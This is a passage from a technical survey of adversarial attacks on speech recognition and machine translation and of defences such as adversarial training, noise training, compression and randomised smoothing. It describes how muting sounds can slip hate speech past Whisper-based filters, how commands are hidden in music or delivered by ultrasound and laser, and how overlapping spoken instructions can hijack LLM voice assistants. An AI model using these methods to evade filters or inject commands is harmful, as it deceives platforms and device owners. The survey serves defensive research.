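| Version | Audiobooks | TED talks | BBC television | Volunteers' recordings | French to English | Korean to English |
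|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 94.2 |
| Base | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 73.1 | 7.9 |
| Small | 98.7 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 97.0 | 53.4 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 97.8 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 10.5 | 15.5 |

Under the attack, the English-only versions produced no text for 92 to 100% of clips. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The audiobook clips that still produced text were mostly long, and even their transcripts lost 42% to 85% of their words. The attack was much less reliable when the larger versions translated speech, but that test changed both the language and the task, so it doesn't show which change weakened the attack. Raina and colleagues did not test the large version.

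Fixed sounds do less damage when no single token determines the outcome. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) added one fixed perturbation, with a hundredth of the speech's power, to three seconds of each clip. This raised the word error rate (WER) of wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser, from 2% to between 10% and 19%.

They also tried to tailor the perturbation to live speech. An attacker can't hear the next few seconds of speech, so their system transcribes what the speaker has said so far, uses a large language model (LLM) to predict how it will continue, and generates a perturbation from the text and the earlier audio. At best, this raised the WER to 35.6%, compared with 12.2% for an earlier real-time method.

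That figure applies only if the attack takes no time to compute, but the system needed 0.6 seconds on average. Without a delay, adding the text raised the average WER by 12 percentage points over a version that used only audio. With a delay of half a second or a second, it raised WER by only 2 to 3 points. Prediction probably doesn't explain the increase either, because replacing the LLM's forecast with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words made the attack weaker at every setting without a delay.

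The muting attack is the more practical of the two. It could get hate speech past a filter that relies on Whisper, or keep a private call from being transcribed. But the attacker must know which version of Whisper will process the file, and Raina and colleagues inserted the sound only digitally. A platform could also flag any clip that contains speech but produces no text. A partly missing transcript would be harder to notice, and Shen (2025) studies attacks of that kind in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extends the muting method to LLMs that accept speech.

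### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers to another model

Sounds computed for the tiny version of Whisper muted none of the clips on the base, small or medium versions, and the sound computed for the medium version failed on the smaller versions. When Raina and colleagues computed one sound on four English-only versions together, it muted only two of those versions.

They attribute this to the fact that no real sound corresponds to the end of a transcript. The word "boy" has a pronunciation, so every model has to represent it in a broadly similar way, close to "boys" and "Boy". The end marker's representation has no such constraint, and its nearest neighbours include "Male" and "Pro" in the tiny version but "Everyone" and "Something" in the medium one.

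Attacks that aim for a whole sentence have transferred just as badly. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) trained nine copies of the recogniser DeepSpeech that differed only in their random starting values. It used Carlini and Wagner's method to compute 17,243 adversarial clips with targets such as "open the door", and none produced its target on another copy. Neither did any of about 240,000 clips made with a second method. Clips also failed to transfer between copies with the same starting values, which the paper attributes to tiny random differences in how graphics cards carry out the training.

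Attacks did transfer when the target was very close to the correct transcript. When the attacker aimed for the transcript the model already ranked second, 6.5% of the quieter clips and 40% of the louder ones also worked on another copy of the model.

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the causes of limited transfer between models. They couldn't find them by changing parts of DeepSpeech, because the transfer rate stayed at 0%. They switched to a toy recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, trained five copies of it, and changed one feature at a time.

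| Change to the digit recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One label per clip instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
| No recurrent layers | 88% |
| Learned sound features instead of fixed ones | 60% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer phrases | 4% |

An attack on a speech recognizer can be harder to transfer to another model than an attack on an image classifier, because a whole sequence has to carry over instead of one label. If each letter of a 20-letter command had a 90% chance of carrying over, independently of the rest, the whole command would carry over only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

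### When attacks do transfer

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that differences between models are the main obstacle, arguing that the failed perturbations were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech. Its counterexample is CommanderSong, a 2018 attack that hides commands in music. CommanderSong's developers made the perturbation withstand random noise, and it transferred from the Kaldi toolkit to the commercial recogniser iFlytek. *The Faults in our ASRs* offers another explanation for the transfer: iFlytek may have been a fine-tuned version of Kaldi.

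Later results show that similar training does help an attack transfer. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) studied recognisers that first learn from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of it. They used two such models to compute 85 adversarial clips, with perturbations at a thousandth of the speech's power, and tested the files on 12 other models. The output matched 50 to 81% of the target's words on six models that had learned from the same kind of audiobook recordings, about 20% on two that had learned from other collections, and 6 to 8% on four without this kind of pretraining. The proportion of sentences matched exactly would be lower, since these figures count individual words.

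Olivier and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to transcribe can rely on a few of the many clues in speech, and that two such models may rely on different ones. Predicting hidden audio requires nearly all the clues, so models pretrained to do this share more that an attack can exploit. Transfer also improved when the attack aimed for a smaller change to the transcript. An attack that only added the word "But" to the start transferred 18% of the time between small models without this pretraining.

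Merely ruining the transcript is easier still. In the same experiment, the WER reached at least 100% on all eight pretrained models and 63 to 91% on the other four. Nafez and colleagues tested a common commercial practice: a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private. Perturbations computed on the public model raised the private versions' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, without the attacker sending them a test clip. The private versions remained vulnerable after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives little protection if the original model is public and the attacker only wants to cause errors.

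Transfer between different designs is less predictable. The perturbations that Xie, Cullen and colleagues computed for live speech raised the WER of HuBERT, another CTC model, from about 2% to as much as 19%, but the WER of Whisper's small version stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Whisper differs from the two CTC models in its decoder, its training and its input, so the test can't show which difference protected it. A decoder doesn't always protect a recogniser, since Zhang and colleagues' louder perturbations, computed on public speech encoders, transferred to several recognisers with decoders.

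The strongest results for chosen commands come from *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Earlier black-box attacks often needed 1,500 to 300,000 queries to the target system, which cost money and can attract attention. Fang and colleagues instead computed each perturbation on four public models of different designs, without querying the target. They hid ten short commands, such as "turn off the light", in songs and report a 100% success rate on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, with an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 21.9 dB.

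This is consistent with the failures with DeepSpeech. Fang and colleagues' search starts from a faint recording of the spoken command, so the audio it produces may keep sounds that any recogniser associates with those words. The commands are also only two to four words long. An attacker has a realistic chance against an unfamiliar system if the command is short and can be hidden in music, but probably not if the attack needs a full sentence from a barely altered recording.

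### From simulated rooms to real ones

A loudspeaker changes the balance of frequencies, a room adds delayed copies of the sound, and a microphone changes it again. Speech survives because it contains many overlapping clues to each word, but a computed perturbation may depend on details that these changes destroy. The attacker also can't know the room's exact response in advance. The usual solution is to compute the attack over many simulated rooms:

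minimise average over h of ℓ( h ∗ (x + δ), t ) subject to size(δ) ≤ limit

Here h is a room's impulse response, h ∗ (x + δ) is the altered recording as a microphone in that room would pick it up, and ℓ is low when the recogniser outputs the target t. Each step of the search draws a room at random, so the perturbation can't depend on one pattern of echoes.

Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to compute their attacks and 100 new ones to test them. Attacks built without room simulation never produced the target transcript. Those built with it produced the exact target about 63% of the time. In the same rooms, the recogniser transcribed only 31% of ordinary clips without error. When they also used masking to make the perturbation less audible, the attack's success rate fell to about 50%.

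Even the less audible version was easy to hear. Listeners reported noise in 83% of those clips, compared with 6% of the originals and all of the clips made without masking. Masking had worked far better on the researchers' clips for direct file input, which didn't have to work when played in a room. None of the attacks worked fully over the air, and the researchers did not claim to have demonstrated a practical threat.

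Protopopov tested the method in a real room in 2026, playing attacks on wav2vec 2.0 from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop's microphone. He simulated more than 700 rooms, the limited frequency range of small devices, and shifts in timing. With all of these and masking, four of ten playbacks produced the exact sentence, and the average WER against the target was 9%. Without the simulated rooms, no playback worked and about 87% of the words were wrong.

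The version with masking did better than the one without it, which never succeeded. But it also took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one, and the longer search may explain the difference. Each setting was tested with ten playbacks of a single clip, and the paper doesn't report the playback distance. The perturbation still sounded like noise.

Causing errors is again easier than making the system transcribe a chosen sentence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds speech from altered sound features. The researchers played the rebuilt speech through a loudspeaker to smartphones facing it indoors. The word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech played the same way, so the playback itself caused few of the errors. The researchers did not vary the room or the distance.

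Several other attacks have worked through the air. Their distances and success rates are below. The figures for the two older attacks come from *The Faults in our ASRs* and from Fang and colleagues' comparison of earlier work.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | Distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong (2018) | The model's parameters | 1.5 m | About 80% |
| Devil's Whisper (2020) | About 1,500 queries | 5 cm to 2 m | About 50% |
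| Fang and colleagues (2024) | No access or queries | About 10 cm | 100% |

The last row is for Siri on an iPhone and Alexa on an Echo Dot, in a quiet office. The average SNR was 15.8 dB, so the perturbation was louder relative to the song than in the tests on online services. *The Faults in our ASRs* gives the average American room as 11 by 16 feet, which can put a loudspeaker nearly 6 metres from the device. An attack could plausibly come from a song playing beside a phone, but success at 10 centimetres is weak evidence that the attack would work from a television across a living room.

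### Hidden, ultrasonic and laser commands

People sent secret commands to voice assistants before researchers learned to perturb existing speech. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) dates the Cocaine Noodles attack to 2015 and lists another physical attack, by Carlini and colleagues, from 2016. Both played newly made sounds that a recogniser transcribed as commands. Listeners could hear that something odd was playing but found it hard to understand. The attacks worked at 30 and 50 centimetres, according to *The Faults in our ASRs*. Qin and colleagues note that attacks of this period targeted older recognisers that did not use neural networks.

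DolphinAttack (2017) worked at 1.5 metres using ultrasound, which people can't hear but some microphones convert into a signal that resembles speech. Light Commands got a similar result by aiming a laser at the microphone from as far as 110 metres.

Ultrasonic and laser attacks exploit the microphone, not the recogniser as adversarial perturbations do. The recogniser receives a signal that contains the command and transcribes it correctly, much as a translation model correctly translates characters stored in a different order from the one a reader sees. A more accurate recogniser would therefore be no safer against them. These attacks also don't need to transfer between models, because they work on any recogniser that can transcribe the command.

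### Laboratory results and real use

*The Faults in our ASRs* argued in 2020 that attacks requiring a model's parameters posed little threat to real voice assistants, because attackers rarely have the parameters and the attacks didn't transfer. Results from Fang and colleagues, who reported the vulnerability to the companies concerned, weaken that argument for short commands. Nafez and colleagues' results weaken it for disruption. But all these results come from tests in which the researchers chose the recordings, equipment and surroundings. The tests show what an attacker could do under those conditions, but not whether or how often criminals use such attacks.

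An attacker may also find it easier to replay a recording or clone a voice than to compute a perturbation. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that most attacks in that field have been tested only digitally, and that slight noise or a small shift in timing can disrupt such a perturbation. Replayed recordings and cloned voices survive loudspeakers and microphones better because they depend less on fine detail.

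An attacker can also get a voice assistant built on an LLM to follow instructions from a voice other than the user's, without making it mishear anything. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested spoken instructions that overlap with the user's speech, including instructions in a foreign language. The attack could still work at 2 to 5 metres, although distance generally weakened the signal.

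## Training, correction and filtering as defences

A developer can make a recogniser or translator more robust by changing its training data, design or input. Several of these defences work well against errors people make by accident. Deliberate attacks are harder to stop, because an attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to evade it.

### Adding spelling errors to the training text

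The simplest defence for a translation model is to misspell the source side of its training text and leave the translations correct, so that the model learns to treat "recieve" like "receive". Collections of real misspellings are small, so developers would prefer to generate errors with a script. Two early experiments gave conflicting results on whether training on scripted errors prepares a model for human ones.

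Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN, their model that builds word vectors from letters, on several misspelled copies of the same text. In each copy, they changed every word that the rule or list of misspellings allowed. The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation.

| Errors in the training text | Clean test | Same errors as in training | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | – | 14.0 |
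| Letter swaps | 32.7 | 34.8 | 13.4 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural errors mixed | 31.3 | 29.8 to 31.6 | 31.6 |

Each model learned to handle the errors it had trained on, but training on synthetic errors hardly helped with natural ones. Training on natural errors did help, though it lowered scores on clean text by nine points.

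Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They left 60% of the training words intact and made one random change to each of the others, either deleting, inserting or replacing a letter or swapping two. They generated new errors on every pass through the text. They tested a Transformer on the same collection of talks, with misspellings from the same kinds of sources.

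| Source language | Words misspelled in the test | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, training with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 10% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

For German, training on text with random errors recovered about half of the quality lost to natural errors and lowered the score on clean text by less than one point.

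Much of the disagreement comes from the types of error used in training. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors reordered or replaced letters, so a word always kept its length. But people often leave letters out or add them. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained on one type of error at a time, deletions raised the score on heavily misspelled German from 12.5 to 17.4 and insertions raised it to 15.0. Swaps gave a score of 14.0 and replacements 12.0, so the two types closest to Belinkov and Bisk's were the least useful on their own. Removing deletions from the full mixture cut the score from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3 points.

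The amount of noise probably explains why training on it worsened translation of clean text. Belinkov and Bisk replaced a word with a misspelling wherever their table had one, so a model trained only on natural errors never saw the correct spelling of many common words. Karpukhin and colleagues' model saw most words spelled correctly. In their experiment, small amounts of swaps or replacements also did little to improve results on natural errors, so the amount of noise is less likely to explain the poor results there. The two experiments also used different networks, so neither conclusion is certain.

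Belinkov and Bisk's success with natural errors is limited evidence, because their training and test errors came from the same table. Karpukhin and colleagues split the natural misspellings into two sets, trained on one and tested on the other. Their model did about as well as one trained without errors. Belinkov and Bisk's model had therefore probably learned particular misspellings as extra vocabulary, which would not help with misspellings missing from the table. Random errors are less realistic but more varied, so a model can't memorise them as easily.

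Training on random errors did not help overall with Reddit comments. The BLEU score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English-to-French translation and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French-to-English. Few words in these comments are misspelled, and many of the unusual forms are far from the standard ones, such as "catho" for "catholique", so learning to restore one missing letter does not prepare a model for them.

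### Faulty translations in the training data

Errors on the other side of a training pair have a very different effect. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, studied faulty sentence pairs, which are common in text collected from the web. They checked 200 German–English pairs from one such collection and found only 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other.

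"On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation" (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) measures how a recurrent translation model is affected by adding different kinds of faulty pairs to a clean training set. The most harmful pairs had a copy of the German sentence in place of its English translation. Adding these in an amount equal to 5% of the clean data lowered the BLEU score from 27.2 to 17.6. At 20%, the score was 5.6, and 60% of the model's outputs were exact copies of the German source. Mismatched sentences did much less harm, lowering the score by only 1.9 points even when there were as many of them as clean pairs. Randomly mismatched pairs contain no consistent rule for the model to learn, whereas copying is simple enough to learn from few examples.

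Peters and Martins cite this work as a warning that training on noise can reduce quality on clean text. But the noise in it closest to spelling errors consists of sentence pairs with the source words in random order and a correct translation. Adding these pairs lowered quality by only 0.3 to 1.7 points, so a developer can add errors to the source fairly safely as long as the translation stays correct.

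### Training on computed attacks

*Adversarial training* replaces random errors with computed ones. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it to give the correct output for the altered input. Michel and colleagues used the loss

(1 − α) · loss(x, y) + α · loss(x̂, y)

where x is the original sentence, x̂ the altered one and y the correct translation of x. With α = 1 the model trains only on altered sentences, and with α = 0.5 both versions count equally. The attack changed three words, chosen from a single gradient computation, so training took less than twice as long as usual.

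The table shows results for a word-based recurrent model translating from French to English. Damage is the percentage by which a letter-swap attack lowered the translation's chrF score.

| Attack used in training | α | Clean chrF | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 | 23.6% |
| Letter swaps | 1 | 55.6 | 15.7% |
| Letter swaps | 0.5 | 55.9 | 16.1% |
| Substitution of any word | 1 | 53.4 | 25.7% |
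| Substitution of any word | 0.5 | 55.6 | 24.9% |

Training on letter swaps reduced the damage by a third with almost no loss of quality on clean text. Training on unrestricted substitutions didn't help in this way, probably because the substitutions made the training pairs wrong. If an attack replaces "Pourquoi" (why) with "construisant" (building) and the correct answer remains "Why do this?", the model learns to ignore the meaning of the source. Attacks that fail to preserve meaning are therefore poorly suited to both training and testing.

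Michel and colleagues tested the successful training only against letter swaps, the same kind of change it used, and not against other attacks or ordinary misspellings. A word-based model replaces every unknown word with the same marker, so it may have learned mainly to guess missing words from context, whereas a subword model would have to learn something different.

### Noise and attacks in speech training

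Developers also add noise to recordings while training speech recognisers. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, tested this on DeepSpeech2, a CTC recogniser with a word error rate (WER) of 9.7% on clean audiobooks. White noise, mostly at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 14 dB, raised the WER to 27%. One extra pass through the training audio, with the same kind of noise added, lowered the WER on noisy recordings to 11%. With noise of twice the amplitude, the extra training lowered the WER from 63% to 16%. The noise was the same in training and testing, so these figures don't show how well the recogniser would handle traffic or background voices.

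Adversarial training is slower for speech recognition than for image classifiers because strong attacks take much longer to compute. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares Whisper's small version with four adversarially trained versions. The training raised the WER on clean English speech from 4.8% to between 5.7% and 5.9%. A standard gradient attack raised the WER to 61.1% for the original model but only to between 8% and 10% for the trained versions. A sound that muted the original model almost completely had hardly any effect on the trained versions.

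These strong results come from tests in which all the perturbations were computed on the original model. Another standard attack, also computed on the original model, still raised the trained versions' WER to between 30% and 39%. An attacker with access to a trained version could compute a new perturbation on it and would probably do more damage.

### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

An *adaptive attack* takes the defence into account. A test that uses only perturbations computed on an undefended model measures whether they transfer to the defended one. Audio attacks that aim for a chosen sentence often fail to transfer even between copies of a recogniser that differ only in their random starting values. Retraining the same recogniser from a new random start could therefore pass such a test as an effective defence, even though an attacker with access to the new copy could defeat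 it by running the attack again.

A defence can also make an attack fail without removing the weakness. If a filter rounds each audio sample to the nearest multiple of 100 before recognition, a tiny change to a sample almost never changes the rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero, and a search that relies on it can't find the damaging perturbations that still exist. Olivier and Raj adapt their attacks to this problem in two ways. When a processing step has no useful gradient, they compute the gradient as if that step left the audio unchanged. When a defence adds random noise, they average the gradient over 16 runs to reduce the effect of the noise in any single run.

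An adaptive attack may still fail because it is poorly designed. A good result therefore shows only that a defence withstood the attacks the researchers tried, unless they also prove mathematically that no perturbation below a certain size can succeed.

### Changing how a model reads text

Some models represent words in a way that certain errors don't change. Belinkov and Bisk represented each word by the average of its letters' vectors, so "receive" and "recieve" get exactly the same vector. Translating from German to English, this model scored 27.5 BLEU on both clean and scrambled text, while charCNN scored only 1.0 on scrambled text. But on clean text it was about seven points behind charCNN, partly because it also gives pairs such as "trail" and "trial" the same vector. It scored 3.3 on keyboard errors and 9.4 on natural errors, both lower than charCNN. Translating from Czech, it scored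 only 3.7 even on clean text.

Training on scrambled words worked better than this design. After this training, charCNN scored 33.6 on scrambled text and 33.7 on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk examined the filters that combine neighbouring letters and found that they now weighted the letters almost equally. The network had learned something close to averaging but lost little accuracy on clean text. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried encoders designed to ignore noise, but got better results by adding errors to the training text.

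Reading single characters or bytes is a more general approach. Swapping two letters then changes only two units of the input, whereas it can change every subword token in a word. Peters and Martins describe the evidence as mixed. Belinkov and Bisk's char2char, which read single characters, still failed badly on swapped letters. A smaller change to the input helps only if the network has learned to treat the original and altered sequences alike. Character and byte models are also slower than subword models.

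Visual text models work from an image of the text instead of its stored characters. In principle, they should resist look-alike letters and invisible characters, which change the stored text but not its appearance. Peters and Martins mention such models but do not test one. They also point out that developers can't add any of these designs to an existing large language model (LLM) without retraining it. Meanwhile, newer models with ordinary subword tokens have gained much of the robustness that these designs were meant to provide.

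### Correcting the source text before translation

A spelling corrector can run before any translation system, including a closed commercial one. Belinkov and Bisk passed misspelled text through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestion for every error, and gave the result to Google Translate. The BLEU score rose from 18.6 to 25.0 for German and from 16.7 to 21.4 for French, still far below the scores for clean text. For Czech, it fell from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often listed many possible forms of a Czech word, and choosing among them requires knowledge of the sentence's grammar.

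Peters and Martins tested two more recent correctors on English. JamSpell chooses corrections using sequences of three words and processes more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The other is a version of mT5, a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to correct spelling. It can use the whole sentence, but it is much slower and sometimes invents text. With letters swapped in every word, the similarity between the misspelled text and the original was 40.0 chrF. JamSpell raised it to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8. Dropped letters were harder to correct, with scores of 63.5 for JamSpell and 83.2 for mT5, because a corrector has to work out which letter is missing.

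How much correction helped translation depended on the translator. When at least half the words were misspelled, correction with mT5 raised the small OPUS model's English–French COMET score by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. GPT-3.5 could already handle most of the misspelled words, so correction helped little and sometimes introduced errors. On clean text, mT5 never lowered any translator's score by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered one by more than half a point.

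On Reddit comments, both correctors made every translator worse.

| English to French, COMET | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best of the three for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| NLLB | 79.2 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Tower | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 |

Many words in these comments are slang or names that a corrector trained on other kinds of text may mistake for errors. With Tower, mT5 improved the translation of 29% of the sentences and worsened 35%. JamSpell affected fewer translations, improving 9% and worsening 24%.

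The last column assumes a perfect choice among the three translations, which requires a reference translation and so isn't possible in ordinary use. Its scores show that correction could help if applied only where it improves the translation. Fine-tuning OPUS and NLLB on Reddit comments still gave higher scores (79.4 and 80.9) than perfectly selected spelling corrections.

### Removing noise from speech

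Speech enhancement programs are designed to recover clean speech from a noisy recording. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested one widely used program, MetricGAN+, on 500 recordings of mock medical consultations in Indian English. They compared four recognisers on the original recordings and under nine noise conditions. Enhancement raised the WER in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. The table gives the WER in per cent for two of the harsher conditions.

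| Recogniser | Hospital noise at 10 dB | After enhancement | Loud white noise | After enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 51.1 |
| Parakeet | 10.9 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 57.8 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 22.5 |

The median increase was smaller than in these cases, at 3.3 points. But enhancement worsened results by 1.3 to 3.2 points even on recordings without added noise.

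Chondhekar and colleagues suggest two causes. A recogniser trained on varied recordings already copes with noise, so it gains little from cleaner sound. Enhancement also removes some speech and adds distortions that are rare in the recogniser's training data. MetricGAN+ was trained to raise scores that predict how speech sounds to people, not to help a recogniser. The study tested only one enhancement program and used artificially added noise, never louder than the speech. The researchers' company, EkaCare, makes Parrotlet-a, but that doesn't affect the comparison of each recogniser with and without enhancement.

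Other work confirms that better sound does not guarantee better recognition. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) connected four enhancement programs to Whisper through an extra module that limits the harm from distortions. With the program CMGAN, the module cut the WER of Whisper large-v3 from 27.2% to 15.0%, even though the enhanced speech had better predicted sound quality without it.

One simple way to limit the harm is to mix some of the noisy recording back in. *Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models* (2025) gives the formula

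mixed = ω · noisy + (1 − ω) · enhanced

where ω is between 0 and 1. Suppose ω is 0.3 and the program has removed all the noise along with a faint "f". The mixture restores the "f" at 30% of its original amplitude, and the noise returns at 30% too, about 10 dB quieter than before. The recogniser then has some evidence for the consonant in much less noise.

This can make enhancement worthwhile even for a large recogniser. In *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026), a new enhancement program lowered the WER of the tiny, medium and large versions of Whisper on two collections of noisy speech. With the large version, mixing a fixed share of the noisy recording into the enhanced sound worked better than using the enhanced sound alone, and letting the system learn the share worked best.

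Another option is to train the enhancement program for recognition. Dissen, Yonash and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network*, placed a neural network in front of Whisper to repair speech with gaps left by lost packets. They left Whisper unchanged and trained the new network both to restore the sound and to lower Whisper's loss. This notably reduced the WER across languages and types of recording, with little effect on Whisper's ordinary performance.

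If developers can retrain the recogniser, enhancement may add little. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested enhancement on speech from people who have difficulty controlling the muscles used for speaking. Enhancement helped Whisper when the model had not been trained on such speech. Fine-tuning Whisper on these speakers helped much more, and adding enhancement then generally brought no further gain, except for speakers with milder difficulties.

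### Filtering out perturbations by compression

Compression discards fine detail, which might include an attacker's perturbation. Prescott and colleagues compared the older formats MP3 and Opus with three neural codecs, which are networks that learn to compress sound. A neural codec turns audio into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Each further codebook approximates the difference that remains, so a codec with more codebooks keeps more detail.

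The researchers computed perturbations on the recogniser alone and then compressed the altered audio. No sample changed by more than 0.1% of the recording's peak. The table gives the word error rate (WER) in per cent.

| Compression | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| DAC | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 5.2 |

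The neural codecs removed most of the damage. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but made wav2vec 2.0 worse, because the very strong compression used here harmed the speech more than the perturbation did. The neural codecs often worked best with a moderate number of codebooks, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

The next attack took compression into account but computed gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged. It could change each sample by up to 0.5% of the peak, five times as much as before. MP3 failed as a defence, with a WER of 59.2% for Whisper, but EnCodec seemed to work better than before, with a WER of 7.1%. The attack on EnCodec was probably weak, because an attacker who knows about a codec can always ignore it, so a larger adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as a smaller ordinary one. Prescott and colleagues found that the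 search had raised the recogniser's loss only slightly.

They then replaced each codebook's hard choice of one entry with a smooth blend of nearby entries while computing the attack, so that the gradient reflected how the codec works. They restored the hard choice for the final test. This attack caused much higher error rates at small and moderate numbers of codebooks, and the advantage of a moderate number largely disappeared. A developer relying on the first test would have chosen a setting for a benefit that an informed attacker could largely remove. The strongest attack in the study used the same settings for every codec, so a better-tuned one might cause more errors. The study didn't test attacks that try to make the system output a chosen sentence.

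### Adding random noise and voting

Carlini and Wagner's quietest perturbations stopped working when they added faint random noise. *Randomised smoothing* turns this fragility into a defence. For a classifier, the system adds different random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation barely changes the overall distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. *Text-CRS* (2023) gives the standard guarantee: the result can't change if the perturbation's total size is below

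R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, R is 1.28σ. The proof covers every perturbation smaller than R, including those that no attack has found.

Voting on whole transcripts doesn't work, because there are too many possible ones. Olivier and Raj report that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. They instead used ROVER, an older method for combining recognisers, which lines up the words by their timing and takes the most common word at each position. If three copies give "open the front daw", "open a front door" and "oven the front door", the vote gives "open the front door", although none of the three is correct.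 With 16 copies and white noise, ROVER cut DeepSpeech2's WER from 27% to 20%, while a vote among 100 whole transcripts left it at 27%. Combining ROVER with training on noise cut it to 9%.

They then ran an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps searching until it finds a perturbation that works. A lower SNR in the table means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

| Defence | WER without an attack | SNR of the successful attack |
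|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing and noise training, quieter noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing and noise training, louder noise | 14% | 8 dB |

The attack still produced nearly all of the target sentence in every case, but against the strongest defence the perturbation needed about nine times the amplitude, which makes it clearly audible. This defence makes secret attacks much harder but does not make the recogniser secure. It also adds errors for every user, attacked or not. Without the noise training, smoothing with an enhancement filter raised the ordinary WER to 17% with the quieter noise and 31% with the louder.

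Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts. Suppose that, with random noise added, the recogniser's WER against some sentence is below a limit k with probability p > 1/2. Then for any perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the WER stays below k with probability greater than 1/2. For a ten-word sentence and a limit of 20%, the recogniser has a better than even chance of making at most one word error. This is much weaker than a guarantee that a label can't change, because that error could be a missing "not".

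The guarantee also covers only very quiet perturbations. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so the added noise has a total size of about σ · √80,000, or 283σ. If p is 0.9, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 1.28σ, which is about 47 dB quieter than the added noise. If that noise is 10 to 14 dB below the speech, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 57 to 61 dB below the speech. The attack on the undefended recogniser was much louder, at 27 dB below the speech, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In the experiments, smoothing protected the recogniser against far larger perturbations than anyone has proved it can. Establishing p with confidence also takes thousands of runs for each recording, which Olivier and Raj consider impractical for large recognisers.

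*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that such a guarantee covers changes to whatever the system adds noise to, whether that is the waveform or features computed from the sound. Newer attacks need not add noise, so a defence designed for small changes to the waveform may not stop them.
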